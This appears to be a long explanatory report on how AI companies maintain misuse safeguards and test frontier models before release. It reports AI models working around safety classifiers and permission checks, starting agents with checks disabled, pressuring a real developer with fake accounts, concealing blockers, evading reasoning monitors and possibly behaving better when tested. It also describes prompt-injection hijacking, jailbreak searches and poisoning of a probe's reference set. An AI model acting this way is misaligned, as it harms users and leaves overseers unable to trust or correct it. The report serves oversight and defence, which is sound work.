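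A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and a cut-off that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the cut-off is now only 1.03 above the average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. Harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking, and therefore the AUC, is unchanged.

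A company would probably notice a rise like that, because users would complain about refusals or, in a two-stage system, the second stage would have to process fifteen times as much harmless text. A probe that had become too lenient would draw no complaints, which is a good reason to measure the rate rather than wait for signs of trouble.

Checking whether a model update has changed a safeguard's false-alarm rate takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimated the new rate from the average and spread of their scores. In the first phase of the study, this caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC caught only 2% of the changed cases. Choosing a new cut-off on the same stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target without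 any new labels.

The repair depends on the stored prompts being harmless. Suppose an attacker slips ten harmful prompts into a set of 1,000. To flag only 1% of the set, the new cut-off has to sit just below the ten highest scores. If those scores belong to the planted prompts, the cut-off will be above the scores of nearly all other harmful prompts. Shire and Kim tried this, and the repaired probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A company takes this risk if it refills its reference set from live traffic without checking the prompts.

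Duan prefers to repair the probe by realignment. Engineers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learn a mathematical map that converts the new model's signals into the old model's form, so the old probe can use them. Judged by AUC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that realignment did not fix the cut-off. With one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried, and with another the results were mixed. The two findings are compatible and suggest that engineers should realign or retrain the probe first, then choose a new cut-off.

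Other researchers are looking for probes that need less of this work. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on a small Qwen model lost 8 to 10 points of AUC after fine-tuning, while a more portable design on a larger Qwen model lost 0.1 to 1.2 points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that kept working after a base model was fine-tuned into a reasoning model on reasoning written by a stronger model. Shire and Kim point out that those probes, at their default cut-off, flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested transfer between unrelated models and found that the maps that fitted the two models' signals most closely were not the ones that transferred the probe best, so the probe itself still needs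 to be tested.

All of this research used open models, and much of it used small ones with modest updates. A jump to a newly trained frontier model is a bigger change, so the results are more likely to understate the problem than exaggerate it. They also describe what would happen if a company left its probes unchanged. Shire and Kim assume this for their analysis and don't claim that any company does it.

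They found that, with the same amount of training, fine-tuning for safety shifted the false-alarm rate more than general fine-tuning did. This affects the order of work before a launch. If engineers fit a probe and then add a last round of refusal training, they have probably changed the signals that the probe reads.

### A round of maintenance

Companies also have to update safeguards between models, because attackers keep finding new methods. Anthropic's October 2024 plan was to update its classifiers regularly with examples from slower monitoring, bug bounties, red teams and incident handling, and to retrain and test them quickly when a new jailbreak appeared. The plan is now on the web page for the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

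The first step in training a classifier is to collect examples of misuse, and real ones are scarce. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations analysed from a single week broke the company's rules on election integrity. That is about five conversations, far too few to train a classifier. Companies therefore add attacks from red teams and examples that other models generate. A successful jailbreak is useful to a company for the same reason, once it has been reported.

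The examples then have to be labelled. Experts can label a few hundred difficult biology questions but not millions of messages, so companies use language models as judges. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe trained this way. The judge left some passages unlabelled, and the researchers dropped those from both the training and the evaluation. If the judge tends to skip the hardest cases, the evaluation will overstate how well the probe works in use. The probe is also specific to one policy and one model, so a change to either means training a new one.

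The next step is to retrain the probe. The labelled examples are the most durable part of the system, because engineers can run them through a new model and fit a new probe to the resulting signals. They can't do this until the new model is close to final, so the work comes late in the schedule.

The engineers then run the regression tests to check that the safeguards still catch harmful requests, and replay harmless requests to see whether the new version refuses more of them. A good overall score can hide a failure in one category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controlled the model update and tried to make a probe miss one kind of harm. The attack succeeded for one of three kinds of harm, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC check nor the false-alarm check detected it. Testing the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from every category did.

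The last step before switching to a new safeguard is to run it silently beside the old one, as Anthropic did for a month with its probe and classifier. This test needs live traffic, which a new model does not have before launch. The company can test a new text classifier on the old model's traffic, but it can test a new probe only once people use the new model. Staff use and a staged release provide the first real traffic. A month-long test would also have been too long for OpenAI in September 2026, when it released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after GPT-6 Astra.

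OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the best-documented example of the whole cycle. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacked OpenAI's biology safeguards from May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so the testers could keep going after being caught.

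UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policy, and trained its classifiers further. By the end, the testers could still find a universal jailbreak, but doing so was slow, required sophisticated techniques, and set off many alarms. If account bans had been switched on, OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

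This work took a lot of labour. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns against the same biology safeguards, about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The collaboration covered two launches in about three months. At the release pace of late 2026, a company would have to run such a cycle continuously and apply its results to whichever model came next. OpenAI had already set up its work with UK AISI as a continuing programme not tied to any one launch.

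### What companies can keep

Much of the cycle depends on records of what users did, but some customers pay for a service that keeps none. Under zero data retention, the company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's answers once it has processed the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they hold other people's confidential information.

Some attacks are hard to detect when messages are examined one at a time. In a jailbreak called best-of-N, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each version looks like a single odd message, and the attack is clear only from the series. A spying campaign spread over many accounts is similarly hard to detect from any one account.

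In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the task of reviewing its data retention rules. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that offering zero retention to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse and to learn from real use. Staff finished an internal report on 29 March. The company had promised to announce within six weeks of the report whether it would set a new public goal, and on 5 May it announced that it would not. It explained that it was already changing its practices for certain future models and did not need another deadline.

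Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and its successors, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can look at material that automated systems have flagged, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. The change applied to organisations that had zero retention. It did not affect ordinary users of Claude, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

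OpenAI took the opposite position in August, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention for its most advanced models. It conceded that its existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. To address this, it developed Private Safety Processing, which keeps the customer's data on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's systems under an encryption key that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI a short signal giving the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI can act on that signal but cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the rollout in September.

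Anthropic then moved towards a similar arrangement. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had told the company that they had difficulty using models with data retention. It worked with more than 100 of them on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system to be introduced in stages from autumn 2026. Here too the data can stay in the customer's own cloud account while automated software searches it for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so for those customers Anthropic has temporarily given up the monitoring it introduced in June.

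Both systems could restore most of the ability to detect attacks spread over time, but they help less with the maintenance cycle. A signal reading "cyber misuse, severe" does not include the text of a new jailbreak, so engineers can train on that text only if the customer shares it. Anthropic's version also relies on the customer to act. That works for a bank looking for a criminal who has stolen an employee's login, but a dishonest customer could choose not to act, so deciding which customers are eligible is also a safeguard.

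### One model in many products

People reach the same model through a chat website, a coding tool, a developer interface or another company's cloud. A safeguard that works in one of these may be missing from another. Under Anthropic's retention rule, for example, customers who buy directly from Anthropic switch retention on for each workspace, and those who buy through Microsoft switch it on for each subscription. The coding tool Claude Code follows the setting of the account it runs under.

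In a public example from the midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters ask. The test covered 151,872 answers, as Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Claude was wrong roughly one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which could have kept someone from voting.

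McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit responded that it had found similar results on the website. If so, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's reply also implies that a business building a voter guide on Claude could not count on the protections that visitors to Claude's own site get.

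The gap dates back to at least the 2024 election, when an Anthropic employee told reporters that the company would add election safeguards to its chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer version later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. There is a reasonable case for some difference, because developers use the interface for many purposes, including research on elections, and an automatic link to a voting website would be a nuisance in most of them. The case is weaker for safeguards against serious harm, since an attacker will choose whichever route has the fewest checks. In 2025, UK AISI found such gaps in OpenAI's products, where configuration faults let harmful content pass in or out without any moderation system checking it.

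OpenAI's response to a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra raises the same issue. In two tests, the model failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to tell the user that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". When it announced the model, OpenAI reported that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Because these instructions are part of Codex and not the model, a developer who builds a different agent on GPT-6.2 Astra gets the original tendency unless they write similar ones. OpenAI will also have to check whether the next model in Codex still needs the instructions and still follows them.

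### After the launch

Releasing a model lets many more people attack its safeguards, and companies use several methods to learn what those people find. One is to enforce the rules and look at who breaks them. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. That total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it is not offered.

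Serious cases need investigators who can connect activity across accounts. Their findings also go into threat reports, which companies use to tell the public and one another about misuse they have found. Anthropic has already dealt with coordinated attempts to use its models for espionage. It wants to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate such attacks with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

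Bug bounties pay outsiders to find jailbreaks before criminals do, but they are slow compared with the release schedule. Anthropic ran bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and went through three generations of them in that time. It also built an automated red-teaming system and gave it the same eight questions for each generation. The system's attack was better than the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and equally good in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

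If the result holds up elsewhere, a company could test every new version of a safeguard by attacking it over a weekend, which would ease one of the tightest parts of the schedule. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and on only one subject. It compared attacks with each other, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers fail. The result also implies that an attacker with a similar system could search just as quickly, although Anthropic can exempt its own system from bans. OpenAI also automates its search for prompt injection attacks. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking program that looks for new ways to hijack its browser agents, and it expects prompt injection to remain a problem for years.

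How quickly a company can repair a fault depends on where the fault is. The fastest well-documented repair followed a July 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. CAISI's team had early access to the agent and kept testing it after release. The team found two previously unknown security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website the user had logged in to.

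At first the CAISI team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. Then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which planted text overrides the agent's instructions. The combined attack got past the protections about half the time. The team had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The team reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

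That speed was possible at least partly because two of the links in the chain were ordinary software flaws, which engineers can correct without retraining a model. Breaking one link was enough to stop this attack, but agents remained vulnerable to planted text, and another case followed within weeks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that put users' Gmail data at risk. OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Radware's researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

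A weakness in a classifier takes longer to repair, since engineers have to gather examples, retrain and test. Anthropic's 2024 plan included a stopgap for this period: changing the model's instructions to reinforce its limits. A fault in the model's own behaviour may need further training, after which any probe has to be rechecked. If none of this is quick enough, a company can bring back an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, or withdraw the model, as happened with Fable 5.

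Older models complicate all of these repairs because companies keep selling them. A jailbreak found on the newest model may also work on its predecessors, and an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough. Companies can reasonably give weaker models lighter protection. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, doesn't change the terms for models below the Mythos class. But companies have to strengthen that protection when a weaker model turns out to be more useful to attackers than expected. Each model on sale also adds maintenance. After a policy change, one retrained text classifier can serve several models, but every model with a probe needs a new probe and a new cut-off.

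## The tests that inform a release decision

Before a company releases a new model, reviewers want to know how much harm the model could do without its safeguards, how well those safeguards withstand attacks, and how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Each question requires its own kind of test, and often a different version of the model.

### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures the most a model can do in a field such as hacking or virology. Refusals distort the result because a model that declines to write an exploit scores zero whether or not it could have written one. Testers therefore reduce the safeguards. Many use a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testers in biology and cybersecurity who tried models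 with and without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model, its staff test Mythos to learn the model's underlying ability and Fable to learn what the public will get.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company starts with automated tests that stand in for the real danger. A low score on some of these tests can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold. Because a high score does not prove that it has, OpenAI then turns to expert red teams and slower outside testing. The company treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, since somebody may later get more out of the model with better prompts or tools. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

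Reviewers would much rather have an upper bound on a model's abilities, but tests are becoming too easy to provide one. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper bound without writing more hard tasks. Instead, it relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic had a similar problem with a test of covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range linked to a threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores were already near the top of the scale and the people being influenced were simulated.

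Tests with human participants give better evidence about real use, but they are slow and small. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from one such test in the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which participants used the model on demanding scientific projects. In a project on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

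Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the conclusion. The objection is fair, because without a number fixed in advance, a score that rises with every model can always look like one more small step.

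### Safeguard tests

A safeguard test measures what an attacker could get out of the complete system, so the model, its classifiers, the product's instructions and account enforcement all need to be in place. Results from a partial system are easy to misread. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the site's instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test of the bare model would have understated the site's protection.

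In Anthropic's agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work most often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that staff ran these tests without the extra safeguards used in production. The low refusal rate is therefore a warning about the model itself, which is only one layer of protection, and doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against the product.

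Testers also have to measure both how many attacks and how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Either a more precise classifier or a more lenient one would produce this drop. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, and checking that claim requires attacking the system.

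One measure of robustness is how long experts need to find a jailbreak. UK AISI's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of model and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This measure is easy to understand, but search times vary a lot by chance. If each figure came from a single search, and a search were equally likely to succeed at every moment, the times for two equally robust systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Several searches by different people would make the comparison much more reliable.

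### Behaviour tests

Behaviour tests look for deception, unauthorised action and sabotage by the model itself. They measure what the model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A tester typically gives the model an ordinary task that includes a temptation to misbehave, such as a password it has no permission to use or a job it cannot finish honestly.

Much of this work is now automated. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model of April 2026, consisted of 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, part of a set of notes on the model's system card. For the audit, Anthropic gave the model real computer tools inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

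Anthropic also tests whether a model could hide bad behaviour if it tried. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at carrying out a side task undetected and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that behaves well but is good at concealment is safe only while it keeps behaving well, and monitoring gives less warning if it stops.

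Another worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. Sandbagging would also undermine the dangerous-capability results, which is one reason OpenAI has let some outside testers read models' reasoning. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found no sandbagging. It did find the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and in very rare cases starting other agents with those checks disabled. These faults occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

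Behaviour tests can decide a release, as they did when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Which version the testers had

Dangerous-capability tests can start earlier than the rest of this work. A checkpoint or a helpful-only version gives a reasonable estimate of the final model's capabilities, provided reviewers allow for what later training might add. METR (2026) made its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. METR considered the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If further training raised the model's ability, METR's estimate is too low for the released version.

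Results from behaviour tests go out of date faster, because the last rounds of training are often meant to change behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that all the most severe incidents came from earlier versions, before the most effective training. In one, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a secured sandbox. Those incidents made the released model look worse than it was. Early results can also make the final model look better than it is, since training that makes a model more persistent at long tasks may also make it more willing to get around an obstacle. A company therefore has to repeat the behaviour tests on the final weights. Results from early versions still matter for internal deployment, because staff may be working with those versions months before the public release.

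Safeguard tests have to be run on the final model with the final safeguards. SecureBio's early version of GPT-6.2 Astra lacked refusals that OpenAI restored before release, so its refusal rate did not represent the released product's.

### Successive models compared

System cards usually compare a new model's results with its predecessors'. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox to see whether models would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Pogorelec reports. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

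OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra were more mixed. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but it did worse on blocker deception. A customer who leaves an agent running overnight may care more about whether it reports obstacles honestly than about its average score.

Comparisons based on a model's written reasoning need particular care. If a company penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Evaluators who compared its reasoning with its predecessor's would then overestimate how well it behaves.

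Anthropic and OpenAI use different scenarios and definitions of failure, so nobody can use these results to rank one company's models against the other's. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, as long as the test has stayed the same.

### How much a failure rate can show

A test with no failures is stronger evidence when it includes more trials. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering it to 0.01%, the rate of the faults Anthropic found in staff use of Mythos 5.1, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Monitoring real work can find faults this rare, which a few hundred test scenarios would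 almost certainly miss.

Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. If their true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good models would appear different one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. The bracketed term measures how much the results vary by luck. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

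| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 3.1% and 39% | 17 |
| 3.1% and 6.2% | about 720 |
| 3.1% and 4.1% | about 5,400 |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | about 121,600 |

The fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is too large to attribute to chance, even in a very small test. (The formula is approximate for so few runs, and an exact calculation requires a few more.) The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would be meaningful only in a very large test, so the two are best treated as tied. With 1,000 runs of each model, a tester could reliably detect a rise from 3.1% to about 5.7%, but would often miss a smaller one. A model described as "about the same as its predecessor" could therefore fail 50% more often.

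The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but in test suites they rarely are. For example, 300 runs might consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each. If each scenario always comes out the same way, the tester has only 30 separate results, and seeing no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5% instead of 1%. Anthropic's 2,300 audit sessions averaged two per scenario, so on this reasoning they count as between 1,150 and 2,300 results. Testers therefore learn more from adding scenarios than from repeating them. Running both models on the same scenarios also helps, because the tester can compare them case by case and often needs fewer runs than the formula gives.

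Large test suites create the opposite problem. The audit of Mythos Preview covered about 30 measures, according to *Overview*, from the notes on its card. If a company put two identical models through 30 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it would have a 79% chance of finding at least one false difference. One small regression may therefore be noise. The company can check by rerunning that test with new scenarios, but it may not have time just before a launch.

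Some capability tests include enough cases for small differences to be meaningful. In a test of 1,829 published security flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. With that many cases, the 8.3-point gap is very unlikely to be due to luck. However, a newer model may have read about more of the flaws in training, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

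### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model may state this suspicion in its reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal signals. A release decision relies on the prediction that the model will behave with customers as it did in the test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, that prediction is unreliable.

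Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Pogorelec reports that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

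A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on it, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An automated investigator examines the model's internal signals during each audit session, and a judge scores the session from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of sessions, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. By the formula above, about 760 independent sessions per model would be enough to distinguish 43% from 36%, but 36% and 35% are practically tied.

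These percentages are not comparable with UK AISI's 96%, or with the 29% of audit sessions in which Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, because each comes from a different method or set of scenarios. The differences between them are not evidence that awareness tripled between April and December.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness shapes a choice without estimating how much safer or more dangerous the choice becomes. A rough calculation shows how much hangs on this. Imagine a test in which a model is suspicious in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3.1% of all runs. (The real figures come from two separate tests.) If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves about 3% of the time with customers too. If the model never misbehaves when suspicious, all the failures fall in the remaining 4% of runs, and it misbehaves in 78% of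 those. The truth is probably much nearer the first figure, but the test itself does little to establish that, because in 1,000 runs only 40 would involve an unsuspecting model.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation, where Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test.

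The researchers found that Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the excuse that the model thought nobody would get hurt. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for release decisions, since a model can also mistake a customer's real work for a simulation.

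Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. Either could also explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. The sample-size calculation shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently from Mythos 5 in that sandbox, but not why. Only improved training would give much reassurance about how the model behaves in other settings.

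More realistic tests would help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a model is being tested. But realism can also be dangerous. UK AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that access let Mythos 5 reach a real person. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of the work around the start of October. Those controls were necessary, but a more closed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

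Models are least likely to mistake real work for a test, which is a strong argument for monitoring them in internal use. OpenAI does this alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training, and auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Researchers could also try to measure directly how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, by weakening the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and running the same scenarios again. A large rise in misbehaviour would be alarming, while an unchanged rate would be reassuring only if the researchers had found the right signal.

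Monitoring is also becoming less dependable with newer models, even as companies rely on it more. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses UK AISI's pre-release model tests to track the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

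### What automation speeds up and what still needs experts

Automated testing is fastest when the same procedure has to run many times. A program can hold thousands of conversations, replay old attacks on each new snapshot of a model and score the results overnight. It can also continue testing after launch. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system matched or beat the best human attacks on the company's biology classifiers in a day or two, which suggests that some of the search for new attacks can also be automated.

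More runs do not correct a faulty judge, though. Suppose an automated judge catches every real failure but wrongly marks 1% of clean sessions as failures. A measured rate of 3.1% would then reflect a true rate of about 2.1%, and nearly a third of the recorded failures would be mistakes. The company could complete all 121,600 runs needed to separate 3.1% from 3.3% and still not know whether the two models differ, because a slight difference in the judge's error rate on each model's writing could produce the whole gap. People have to read a sample of sessions, including ones the judge passed, to find out how often it errs.

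Experts are hardest to replace when the outcome that matters can't be observed, as with biological weapons, since no company can let someone build one to see whether its model helps. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to invent their own biological scenarios and work through them from start to finish with a helpful-only model. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. A specialist can see when a fluent answer leaves out an essential step. An automated grader may miss the omission, particularly if it is built on a similar model with the same gap in its knowledge.

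Experts also check the tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, models whose weights anyone can download, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve by doing the same. OpenAI asked outside groups to review the method because few of them had the equipment to repeat the experiment. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the final training process.

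Writing new tests may be the slowest part of testing. METR needed harder tasks to set an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, and those tasks also had to be realistic and possible to grade. By watching the model work, METR's staff also learned things that a pass rate would have missed. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such weaknesses were part of the argument that the model could not yet run a research project by itself, and evaluators have to look for them again in each successor. Mowshowitz doubts that the biology exercises, which have so far shown modest gains from one model to the next, would detect a sudden jump before it happened.

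## Who decides inside the companies

Test results alone rarely determine whether a model is released. Anthropic's reviewers had to judge whether modest gains in biology exercises left Mythos 5.2 short of a threshold, and OpenAI's had to judge whether results such as a chained attack on a browser qualified Astra as Critical. At OpenAI, the chief executive then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated officer decide together. Others can advise them, object or, in a few cases, overrule them.

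### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure. Staff first prepare a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of the automated tests and notes anything that affects how to interpret them. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study. It also considers how sound the tests were and is not bound by a high score.

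If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, give evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems. For malicious users, staff might argue that monitoring would catch them in time or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, they might argue that it cannot carry out a long attack alone or that its permissions prevent it from doing damage.

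The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or call for stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible when an extra filter would solve the problem, but it also gives the group a reason to propose a filter before a delay.

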